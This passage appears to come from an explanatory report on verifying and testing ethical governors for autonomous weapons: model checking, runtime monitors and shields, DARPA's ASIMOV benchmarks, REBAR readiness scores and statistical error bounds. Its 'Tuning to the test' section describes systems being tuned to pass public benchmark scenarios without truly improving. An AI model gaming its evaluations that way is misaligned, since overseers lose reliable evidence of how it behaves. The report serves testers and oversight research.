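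Override drills should include cases where the operator must stop a strike on friendly troops that the governor has permitted, and cases where the governor is wrongly blocking fire that would save them. Testers record how long the correct action takes and how often operators press the wrong control. They should sometimes change the governor's ruling just as the operator acts, and pause the drill to ask the operator what the next command will do. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case would probably have answered that question wrongly. To test the second key, an operator working with the testers can request an unlawful strike, and testers can count how many superiors approve it.

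Finally, testers should check whether people and the machine miss the same cases. Operators should first judge each case without seeing the machine's answer. In 1,000 cases with protected targets, an operator with a 10% error rate will miss about 100. A machine with the same error rate should miss about 10 of those 100 if the errors are independent, but about 60 in the shared-error example. Testers can then repeat the trial on comparable new cases, this time showing operators the machine's answers. If joint misses rise sharply, operators are trusting the machine too much and need different training or displays. If joint misses were already common in the first trial, a new source of information would probably help more.

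## What formal verification can prove about a governor

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish what a governor would do in every case that a model of it allows, whereas trials show what it did in the cases tested. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) describes model checking as the most popular kind of formal verification. In model checking, a computer searches every state a system can reach for one that violates a stated property.

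### Model checking a small governor

Suppose a governor keeps track of three yes-or-no facts: whether it believes a hospital is in range, whether an order to attack is in force, and whether it currently permits release. All three start at "no". At each step, one of these events happens:

- The sensors change the governor's belief about the hospital.
- The commander gives or cancels the order.
- The governor makes a ruling. It permits release if the order is in force and it believes no hospital is in range. Otherwise it withdraws permission.

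That is the whole model. The tester then states a property, such as that the governor never permits release while it believes a hospital is in range. In temporal logic, where □ means "always" and B means "the governor believes", this is

□¬(release permitted ∧ B(hospital in range)).

The checker lists every state that the governor can reach in one step from the start, then every state it can reach from those, and so on until no new ones appear. If a state violates the property, the checker prints the steps that led there, which form a counterexample. It finds one here after three steps:

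| Step | Event | Believes hospital in range | Order in force | Release permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | No | No | No |
| 1 | Commander gives the order | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Governor makes a ruling | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Sensors report a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hospital rule is correct and the ruling at step 2 complied with it, but the permission stays in force after the belief it was based on has changed. Searching the written rules for conflicts would not reveal this fault, because the fault depends on the order of events.

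The designer can repair the governor so that any change in the belief or the order cancels the permission in the same step. The original model can reach all eight combinations of the three facts, but the repaired model can reach only five. None of those five violates the property, so the checker has proved the property for the repaired model.

The proof still assumes that the program updates its belief and cancels the permission "in the same step". If the real program cancels the permission a few milliseconds later, the bomb could leave the aircraft in between. A governor that never permits anything would also satisfy the property, so the tester should check separately that the governor can reach a state in which it permits release.

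### Checking the program itself

Testers can close the gap between model and program by running the checker on the program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for software agents written with its Java toolkit, running them on a modified virtual machine that explores every path the code can take. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that this happens offline, so it doesn't slow the agent down in use. One example property in the paper is that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal, which could hold even if the robot were lost.

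AJPF could not check the Georgia Tech prototype's Lisp interpreter as written. But researchers have used the tool on the consequence engine, the Bristol design that simulates each action before a robot chooses one.

### A robot, two "humans" and a hole

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked an engine for a small robot that had to reach a target while keeping itself and two "humans" out of a hole. The study did not involve weapons.

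Winfield's team had already tried the engine on real e-Puck robots, with other e-Pucks playing the humans. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

That program was written in Python and picked the action with the best weighted score. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in AJPF's toolkit and gave it strict priorities, so their proofs apply to the rebuilt version. It works as follows:

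1. Simulate every available action and record what would happen to the humans and the robot.
2. Add up the severity of the outcomes for humans, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
3. From those, keep the actions with the lowest total for the robot.

The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target. Severity might be 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole, so the robot would bump into someone to stop them from falling in.

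This kind of model checking needs a finite number of states, so the researchers used a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because they sometimes did. In some states the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot, which moved in straight lines, would have fallen in on its way to the human.

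Dennis and colleagues then tried a narrower property. Whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never afterwards believe that human 1 has fallen in:

□((B(human 1 in danger) ∧ B(safe path to human 1)) → □¬B(human 1 in hole)).

The outer brackets make the first □ cover the whole implication. If it covered only the part before the arrow, the property would apply only to runs in which human 1 was in danger at every moment, and would guarantee almost nothing.

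AJPF proved the property for human 1 and an equivalent one for human 2. The researchers had not necessarily expected both to hold, since a robot can't rescue two people at once. Both held because of a quirk of the grid. The humans had to move before the robot could detect any danger, and by then it had always gone to the same far corner. Whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked the robot's path to human 2, so the second property did not require it to rescue human 2.

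The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker, to calculate exact probabilities. Human 1 never fell in, but human 2 fell in 71.875% of the time, so the modelled robot always kept at least one human safe and kept both safe about 28% of the time. The real e-Pucks did worse, keeping at least one human safe 58% of the time and both safe 9% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, which lets the robot go anywhere in one step.

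A further check removed the grid. The researchers gave the engine four abstract actions and used AJPF to assign each one any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision or the robot in a collision. They don't report the number of states, but 4 yes-or-no outcomes for each of 4 actions give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. It selected an action that it predicted would put the robot in the hole only if it predicted that every other action would put the robot in the hole, a human in the hole or a human in a collision.

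This result is more useful for governors because it doesn't depend on where anyone stands on a grid, but it covers only four actions and one step of prediction. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine cannot detect when a harmless action now will leave it with only harmful ones later.

### Correct reasoning, true beliefs and lawful rules

A manufacturer who says that a governor is "verified" could mean any of these claims:

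- The governor acts correctly on what it believes.
- What it believes is true.
- Its rules state the law.

Model checking proves only that the governor acts correctly on its beliefs. In the three-fact model, if a hospital is missing from the map and the sensors don't recognise it, the governor believes that no hospital is in range. It can then permit a strike on the hospital without violating the verified property. The proof also doesn't check whether the rules are complete, so it would still hold if the rule-writer had protected hospitals but forgotten ambulances.

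In the 2015 grid, the simulation supplied the robot's beliefs about danger, so they were true. A governor in the field gets its beliefs from cameras, maps and classifiers. Dennis and Fisher propose an "ethical arbiter" that reasons over evidence from several specialised components, so that engineers could verify the arbiter's logic separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

In *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, Slocombe and Dennis (2021) give a similar reason for having a governor: it can stay simple enough to analyse while the rest of the machine grows complicated. They note that a governor that understood more of the context could make finer judgements but would be harder to verify.

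### Monitors and probabilities

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a running system against a stated property and intervenes if the system violates it. It can catch some false beliefs by comparing them with other evidence. If the governor's beliefs list a field as empty but a second camera shows thirty people there, the monitor can block the strike. It can also check the assumptions behind a proof, such as whether the program cancels a permission as soon as the belief changes. But if the map omits a hospital and neither camera identifies it, the monitor has no conflict to detect.

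Shielding is similar to monitoring but stricter, because a filter blocks or corrects any action that would violate a formal specification. According to *Mechanical Conscience*, building a shield normally requires a model of the environment as well as the specification. If that model omits the hospital too, the shield will allow the strike.

Probabilistic models can include false beliefs by representing the world and the governor's beliefs about it separately. Suppose a hospital is in range in 2% of ordered strikes, and the sensors miss it 5% of the time. The repaired governor would permit release near a hospital in 1 of every 1,000 ordered strikes (0.02 × 0.05). If it required two sensor readings that showed no hospital, and their errors were independent, the figure would fall to 1 in 20,000.

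A checker such as PRISM can do this calculation for far larger models, but it needs the 2%, the 5% and the degree of independence as inputs. The robot study's figure of 71.875% similarly depends on an assumed 50% chance that a human moves. If the inputs are right, probabilistic checking shows how often false beliefs would lead to a forbidden strike, but the inputs can only come from trials.

### Can anyone write the law down?

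Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are the right ones. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes earlier proofs as showing that an agent picks the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy". For a weapon, that policy also has to match the laws of war.

Schieman (2024), who teaches at West Point, doubts in *LAWS and the Law* that this will be easy. Arkin argues that machines could obey the law more consistently than soldiers. Schieman replies that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires. He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to understand this because they do it without effort, and he identifies three difficulties for a machine.

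Rules differ in kind. Schieman compares a computer instruction ("if the value is 1, write 0") with the rules of chess, some of which require a move while others, such as castling, permit one. The 2009 governor has no way to represent permissions. Laws also range from very specific to very general.

Newer formal methods can express more. *Formal Raising* mentions work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then model-checks the result. This covers permissions, but somebody still has to turn a general principle into specific conditions.

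The meaning of legal terms can also vary. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that what this rule demands depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". A high standard makes the rule very strict and a low one makes it permissive, and communities may differ about which applies. A programmer could create a yes-or-no term called ReasonablePrecautionsTaken, and a model checker could prove that the governor never fires when the term is false, but the proof would not show what makes the term true.

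The last difficulty is that rules depend on one another and on the whole situation. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, although a newcomer wouldn't guess that from the text. In counterinsurgency campaigns, rules of engagement often let soldiers fire on vehicles that appeared to be carrying the wounded but lacked the protected emblem. Fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. But the emblem exists to protect care for the wounded, so a soldier has to weigh the local order against the purpose of the law. A governor with one rule about emblems and another about vehicles would decide whether to fire without considering that purpose.

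Schieman takes seriously the objection that a weapon only has to act lawfully, whether or not it understands or represents the law. He answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would at best learn something close to the law. It might learn to spare civilians in most circumstances, although the law forbids ever targeting them deliberately. He also calls such systems brittle outside their training, but that criticism dates from the early days of ChatGPT, and models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks. His worry that nobody can tell which rule a trained network has learned is stronger, and is a good reason to want explicit rules in a governor, despite the difficulties he identifies in writing them.

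### A narrow part of the law for a narrow mission

Supporters of governors can reply that no weapon needs all of the law. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea needs no rule about surrender, because missiles carry no people. It probably doesn't need a rule about cultural property either. Lawyers can decide before the voyage what precautions are reasonable and express them as a minimum target speed, a direction of approach and a check for friendly signals.

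Charisi and colleagues support the general point, though they aren't writing about weapons. They find that explicit rules suit limited domains where designers can predict the decisions that will arise. They also warn that designers can encode a general term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. Losing the rest of the term's meaning is a serious problem for a judge, but it may be acceptable for a weapon with a single task.

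The reply is convincing as long as the mission stays narrow. The Patriot's job of shooting down missiles was also narrow, but its software classified a British Tornado as a missile. Even a drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert may have to follow the law on people who are out of action, because the crew of a burning tank may climb out wounded. Designers should therefore write the mission's assumptions down as properties, such as "no people outside vehicles", and have a monitor impose the null response when one fails. For a drone that attacks convoys near towns, those assumptions would fail so often that the narrow rule set would be of little use.

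Validation can test whether the chosen rules match human judgement. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. Military lawyers could take the ethicist's role in testing a governor. Unlike a proof, which covers every state in the model, their agreement with the governor would be evidence only about the dilemmas they considered.

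### Learned components with symbolic rules

Some recent designs let a trained network interpret the situation or choose actions, and use explicit rules to constrain it. Engineers can hope to verify the rules, but not the network.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three modules. A moral module infers from the facts which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which can be almost any AI system, picks a specific action. A guard then blocks the action if it doesn't belong to a permitted type.

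One example is an AI therapist. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The moral module has a rule to protect private data, including his location, so the therapist can't call for help and does nothing. A human adviser objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the module adds a rule that requires reporting such risks and overrides the privacy rule. If the therapist later tries to report a risk by phone, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

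In another version, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The module has no ranking between respecting his wishes and reporting the risk, so it passes both on as permissible for the decision module to choose between. The guard would accept either. In a weapon, this would let the learned component decide the cases that the rules failed to settle. The 2009 governor would hold fire in those cases.

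Jahn and colleagues say GRACE supports formal verification and statistical guarantees, but they prove no theorem about it in their main text. They leave automatically constructing the guard's monitor to future work and accept that its check may be "probabilistic at best" in some settings. Simple implementations of GRACE exist for a reinforcement learner and a language model, and a full one is in development. The adviser's corrections change the rules, so engineers would have to repeat any proof after each correction.

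The robot-arm governor by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut promises more than it delivers. Its introduction announces "formal compliance conditions", but the method and results contain none. The arm moves to a safe position if this risk score reaches a threshold:

R = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*.

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the action is unsafe, *U* measures the classifier's uncertainty and *V* is the variance of its two probabilities. The variance is greatest when the classifier is certain, so the last two terms largely cancel. Together they always add between 0.05 and 0.10, so the score hardly responds to uncertainty. A model checker could easily prove that the arm stops whenever *R* reaches the threshold, but that would not help with the 419 unacceptable actions that the classifier mistook for acceptable.

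*Mechanical Conscience* does contain proofs. Its filter replaces the controller's proposed action with the action *u* that minimises

(distance from the proposed action)² + η × Ψ(*u*),

where Ψ adds up the weighted violations of every norm and η sets how strongly they count. The paper proves three propositions:

- Ψ is zero exactly when the action satisfies every norm, provided that every norm has a positive weight.
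- A best correction exists if the norms vary continuously with the action and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded.
- If designers put more weight on the norms, the best policy for the new weighting never has a higher expected total of violations.

None of these ensures that the corrected action satisfies the norms. Suppose the controller proposes a value of 10, the limit is 5, and each unit above the limit counts as one unit of violation. With η = 4, the filter chooses 8, because moving to 5 would depart too far from the proposal. It reaches the limit only if η is at least 10. If the choice is between firing (1) and holding fire (0), and holding fire breaks no norm, the filter approves a forbidden shot whenever η × Ψ is below 1.

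The paper's simulation is consistent with this. Four agents crossed a shared space, and the full filter reduced near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The filter greatly reduced violations of the norm but did not eliminate them. The paper also assumes that someone has specified the norms correctly, so its proofs don't address Schieman's problem.

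The paper presents lasting trust between people and machines only as a larger goal. It calls this trust "resonant dependability" and defines it as the expected running total of violations approaching zero over time. But that total can never fall, so it can approach zero only if the expected violation is zero at every step.

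## Simulation trials and ethical readiness scores

A simulation trial runs a weapon's actual software in invented scenes and records what it does. Testers can stage thousands of attacks near hospitals without endangering anyone, and they know who every simulated person really is. They then have to turn the logs into a result that a commander can use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to work out how through a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values).

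### The ASIMOV programme

In its 2024 solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA asked for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme's teams test existing software whose workings they can inspect. The programme doesn't build weapons or fund new algorithms. DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons as the subject because it considers them the most demanding case.

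In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that the University of New South Wales is working with Arizona State University. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

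The solicitation set out two phases of 12 months each. In Phase 1, teams break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things they can test, and build a simulator that generates scenarios. Phase 2 adds harder scenarios, such as enemies who fake protected status, and government testers may compare the simulated sensor data with real data. DARPA set these targets for the benchmarks themselves:

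| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test cases that the benchmark can score accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials, with slight variations, in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the team can cut the number of inputs while keeping 90% of Phase 1 coverage | None | Not yet set |

A benchmark could meet the Phase 1 target for repeatability and still return the wrong level in almost a third of trials. DARPA's worked example defines repeatability more loosely than the table does. It counts 30 matching scores in 50 similar trials as 60%, whether or not the scores are correct, so a benchmark that gave every weapon a 5 would be 100% repeatable.

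Counting two years from the December 2024 announcement, the programme would run to the end of 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's web page, listed no results in January 2026, and no coverage or repeatability figures appear to be public for any team. Some of the teams have published papers, the latest in May 2026. The policy that the benchmarks are supposed to reflect is also changing. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon was updating its rules on AI weapons under an order from President Trump.

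### From a mission to a tree of claims

Arkin is now working on the testing problem with Alan Wagner of Penn State and with Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, carries no date, but its DARPA contract number appears to belong to the US fiscal year that began in October 2024. It describes a method under development and reports no test results. The method of Arkin and colleagues works as follows:

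1. Testers describe a mission in terms of its key events and the things that can vary. The paper's example is the convoy near the hospital, where the variables might include the number of vehicles and their distance from each building.
2. A scenario generator produces many variants of the mission.
3. Before any simulation, testers score the ethical difficulty of the mission and the ethical capability of the weapon. They judge capability from records of its functions, design and earlier testing. Neither score changes between trials.
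4. The weapon's software runs through the variants, and testers score its conduct in each run.
5. "Test ports" expose the weapon's intermediate reasoning, such as what it took the target to be and what it noticed nearby, as well as its final decision.
6. Testers use these records as evidence for a tree of claims and derive a readiness level from the scores for difficulty, capability and conduct.

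The top claim in the tree is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can observe that directly, so the team divides it into five claims, one for each Pentagon principle, and keeps dividing until it can check each one against a record. For example, "the weapon is governable" might lead to "the weapon obeys an order to stop", and then to "the weapon cancels its attack within one second of the order". The team can confirm or refute that last claim from the simulator's log.

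An investigator can trace a bad score down the tree to the run that caused it. But passing every test at the bottom supports the claim at the top only if the tree leaves out nothing important, just as the governor's decision rule depends on a complete list of prohibitions.

Arkin and colleagues don't give a formula for combining difficulty, capability and conduct. The capability score comes partly from documents, so if the formula lets capability offset poor conduct, a manufacturer could raise a weapon's level by improving the documents.

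### The numbers and letters

The result is an Autonomous Readiness Level (ARL) for each of the five principles. Each ARL has a number for legal compliance and may have letters for ethical capabilities that exceed legal requirements.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use of the weapon is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
| Higher numbers | Increasing percentage improvements on that minimum |
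| A | Double intention: the weapon deliberately tries to reduce civilian harm |
| B | Honour: it can avoid attacks that are lawful but dishonourable |
| C | "Jus ad bellum assurance", which concerns the justice of going to war |
| D | It reasons about context to help soldiers with difficult choices |

A score of 0 applies to a proposed use of a weapon, so the same drone could score 0 in a crowded city and 3 over open sea. A weapon that looked for a way to spare the taxi in the convoy scenario might earn an A. The D could apply to child soldiers. Troops may lawfully fight child soldiers who are openly hostile, but would much rather avoid killing them.

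The C is puzzling because a drone can do very little about whether a war is just. Arkin and colleagues also discuss an attack's long-term effects on the population after the war (*jus post bellum*), but no letter stands for this concern, so the C may be a slip.

The numbers above 1 need more explanation too. If the measure is civilian deaths, a fall from ten to eight is a 20% improvement, but it is much less clear what a 20% improvement in traceability would be. Since the letters represent capabilities beyond the legal minimum, testers should withhold them from any weapon that scores 0, so that a manufacturer can't advertise an illegal use as "0A".

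West Point has begun using software in class that gives ethical scores to people rather than weapons. According to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the software scores people's tactical decisions about how to use autonomous weapons.

### A drone that marked targets beside civilians

The most substantial published trial appears in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded benchmark whose authors include staff of Kitware and the simulation company Duality. Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with Kitware and CoVar on ASIMOV.

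In REBAR, a language model converts a written description of a scenario into settings for a photorealistic simulator. Other software varies those settings and can produce tens of thousands of versions of the scenario. The team divided the five principles into 43 attributes, then into 121 behaviours, and then into 135 observable checks.

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports what it finds. Across 215 configurations, it classified enemies, bystanders and other objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that were close to civilians, even in configurations that the benchmark rated as easy. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

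This finding is useful because the drone's mission success rate would have hidden it. It was also predictable, because none of the drone's published conditions for engaging a target concerns bystanders. The conditions are a sufficiently confident detection, sightings from several angles and a consistent label from frame to frame. The paper describes no governor, so the trial shows that the benchmark can detect a missing check. Running the same drone with and without a governor would reveal much more about governors.

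REBAR also produces an Autonomy Readiness Level, but this measures something different from Arkin's ARL. REBAR's score runs from about 0 to 100 and reflects the difficulty of the checks that the drone passed. Testers rate factors such as rain, fog and altitude, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the check. A flight in thick fog without rain therefore counts as easy. This rule is cautious about giving credit for a pass, but it makes a failure in those conditions look worse than it was.

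When a drone passes several checks, its score is the lowest of their difficulties. Failed checks drop out of the score and reduce a separate "confidence" figure, which is the share of checks passed. The paper's own example shows the effect:

| | Check rated 30 | Check rated 80 | Check rated 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
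| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone would have scored 30 if it had passed every check in both runs, but failing one raised its score to 40. Diller and colleagues chose this approach because it tracks successes and failures separately, which works as long as everyone reads both figures. A buyer who compared only the scores would prefer the drone that failed. Counting a failed check as 0 would fix this, giving run 2 a score of 0 and the drone an average of 15.

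### How an average can hide an attack on a school

Suppose two drones each fly five simulated missions, and testers score their legal compliance from 0 to 100. Drone A performs perfectly on the first four missions, then bombs an occupied school on the last. Drone B's performance is unimpressive, but it never commits a grave violation.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Lowest |
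|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Drone B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Drone A ranks first by average score. Under a minimum rule, a weapon can't score higher than its worst run, so drone A gets 0 and no number of good missions can make up for the school. Testers can apply the same rule to the checks within a run, so that excellent record-keeping can't offset an unlawful attack.

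REBAR uses minimums but doesn't provide this protection. It takes the lowest score among the checks the drone passed, then averages over the runs.

A minimum rule should apply only to grave violations. Otherwise, a late log entry could disqualify a weapon just as bombing a school would. The rule also penalises thorough testing. If a drone commits a grave violation in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while a trial of 10,000 runs is almost certain to. A manufacturer could therefore get a better minimum by testing less. Testers should fix the number of runs in advance and publish the number of grave violations next to the score.

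### Letting the data set the weights

A minimum rule can reject a weapon, but it doesn't determine how much weight each ethical concern should get when several options are lawful. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass of UNSW propose calculating those weights from the simulation data. They argue that people can't judge every choice in a very large set of simulations, so people should design the ethical measures beforehand, software should weigh them, and people should then choose among the best options.

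In the researchers' invented use case, a weapon guards a patrol as enemy armoured vehicles approach. The use case has two attributes, force protection and proportionality, and two scenarios. The first scenario gives more prominence to protecting the patrol. The second is ethically more complex, and the weapon is less likely to fire. The researchers drew 1,200 random values to stand in for simulation results, so the study didn't test any weapon software.

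| | Force protection: mean (variance) | Proportionality: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

Their entropy method first works out each scenario's share of an attribute's total variance. For force protection, the shares are 7.0/9.5 = 0.74 and 2.5/9.5 = 0.26. For proportionality, they are 0.2 and 0.8. It then calculates the entropy of the shares *p*, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

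E = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

This gives 0.576 for force protection and 0.500 for proportionality. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46. The expected utility of using the weapon is then:

- Scenario 1: 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94
- Scenario 2: 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.92

The method therefore ranks scenario 1 as the better place to use the weapon. Akay and colleagues tried two other methods. In the expert method, a specialist guesses the variance shares, and attributes get more weight where the guess differs from the data. The comparison method weighs each attribute's entropy against the others'.

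| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The expert method reverses the ranking, which Akay and colleagues take as a sign that human judgement matters. But the expert never says how important each attribute is. Proportionality gets 93% of the weight because the expert's guess about it was less accurate.

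With two attributes, the comparison method's formula gives both the same value (the sum of the two entropies minus 1), so the weights are equal regardless of the data. The entropy method gives the most weight to an attribute whose variance is similar in every option, because entropy is highest when the shares are equal, although Akay and colleagues argue that such an attribute deserves less weight. A common alternative is to weight each attribute by one minus the ratio of its entropy to the maximum. With the same data, that gives weights of about 0.38 and 0.62, and scenario 2 scores higher, at 9.2 to 8.2.

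A more basic objection is that low variance in casualties should not reduce their weight in a readiness score. By the paper's reasoning, casualties that are high in every scenario should count for less because they don't help to distinguish between the options. This is fair when someone must choose among equally deadly plans. But in a readiness score, civilian deaths would then matter least for a weapon that killed many civilians in every run, which would be perverse.

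Akay and colleagues reply that the commander has already approved each measure and its scale, so the numbers reflect each measure's importance, and that a human makes the final choice. This helps only if people have set the scales carefully. The paper defines its utilities as running from 0 to 1, but averages in its use case reach 15.

They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method in action to decide whether to fire. That would be a large step back from the 2009 governor, which tests proportionality separately and blocks any strike that fails. In a weighted sum, enough force protection can outweigh any breach of proportionality.

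### When lawyers disagree

A simulator can supply the correct answers (the test oracle) for questions of fact, such as who is a civilian, because its designers set those facts, but it can't determine whether the harm to civilians was excessive. A workshop summary on the US Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, says that, for ethical AI in general, ordinary software testing may not work where the right answer depends on judgement in context. In another abstract on the page, Don Brutzman and Curt Blais warn that people too easily treat the measurements they know how to take as support for the conclusions they want.

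Arkin and colleagues leave the legal minimum to a military lawyer, but two lawyers may set it differently. Suppose a drone attacks a small convoy with three predicted civilian deaths. One lawyer would accept up to four deaths for that target, and another only two. The attack would then score at least 1 with the first lawyer and 0 with the second. Testers shouldn't average the scores, because an attack is either legal or illegal. They should report both scores and explain the disagreement, so that the commander knows the drone's legality depends on a contested judgement.

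DARPA's programme has an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal questions that reviews scenarios and results. The group brings in people with different views, but it can't settle what the law requires.

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded project from MIT and Saab, uses a language model in place of human judges. GPT-4o receives the measured outcomes of two simulated scenarios and a written statement of what someone cares about, then picks the scenario that better fits the statement. The software learns from these choices and selects the next scenarios to simulate. The researchers tried it on power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routes, but not on weapons. It proposed up to twice as many of the most relevant test cases as rival methods did.

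For the power grid, the team also compared a person who mainly wanted to serve neglected areas with one who mainly wanted low costs, and the software led them to different cases. Weapon testers could run one search for each lawyer's standard, then ask the lawyers to discuss the scenes where the standards lead to opposite judgments.

The language model can apply a standard quickly, but it can't show that the standard is right. Parashar and colleagues measured success mainly with formulas they had written to match their own instructions to the model. They found that the results changed little when they varied the model and the wording, but they still recommend ongoing checks against human values. Before using a model this way for weapons, testers would have to compare its verdicts with those of military lawyers on scenes it had not encountered.

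Some tests avoid the dispute altogether, such as the earlier check that adding civilians never turns a refusal into a permission.

### Whether simulated people resemble real ones

DARPA concedes that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors record, but argues that ASIMOV measures how a weapon reasons about ethical problems, and other tests can measure how well it detects objects. In REBAR, testers can separate the two by replacing the drone's vision with perfect information, a version of the replay with true facts described earlier.

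Testing with perfect vision is a good way to locate a fault, but a high score is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform when it has to identify people for itself. A commander would need results for the whole system, with its real cameras and classifier.

The behaviour of simulated people is harder to check than their appearance. After an explosion, some real people run away, and others run towards it to help the wounded. Fighters may pretend to surrender. The published settings for civilians in the REBAR experiment cover their number and how close they stand, but not what they do.

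Testers can measure the difference between simulated and live results by recreating staged trials in the simulator. If the governor holds fire for 99% of simulated surrenders but only 90% when live actors perform the same surrenders, the simulator is too easy. Testers should also let scenes continue after the first decision, because a drone's hardest decision may come when rescuers arrive after its first strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military targeting, uses simulations with many turns because tests of a single response can miss risks that emerge later.

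### Tuning to the test

DARPA wants the benchmark tools to be open to everyone. This lets outsiders find errors in the scoring, but it also lets developers practise on the test. Saab presents this as a benefit, saying that its gradual stress testing "helps autonomous systems learn" better behaviour. Training on difficult scenarios is sensible, but it becomes a problem if the same generator also produces the test.

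Ten thousand versions of the convoy scenario, with different weather and distances, still test the drone only on a convoy near a hospital. A developer could tune the drone to recognise the simulator's model of a hospital without improving its response to real ones. In REBAR, users can also adjust the tables that set the difficulty of each check. A manufacturer with access to these tables could rate light rain as a severe challenge and earn a high score for handling it, so testers should control the tables.

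DARPA's main safeguard is an independent government team that checks each benchmark's performance and can add its own scenarios and software. The same arrangement would suit weapons if the team's scenarios stay secret and differ in kind from the public ones. A drone that scores 95 on public scenarios and 70 on equally difficult secret ones was probably tuned to the public ones. A manufacturer who can resubmit a weapon after every failure will gradually learn what the secret scenarios contain, so testers need new ones for each attempt.

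## How much evidence would justify use

Even a governor that passes every secret scenario may have been lucky. Suppose it makes a grave error, such as permitting an attack on a civilian, in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent trials contain no such error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

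*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a governor makes no errors in a series of independent trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the 95% upper bound on its error rate. (The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up.) A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or more than 4,500 if the governor makes one error.

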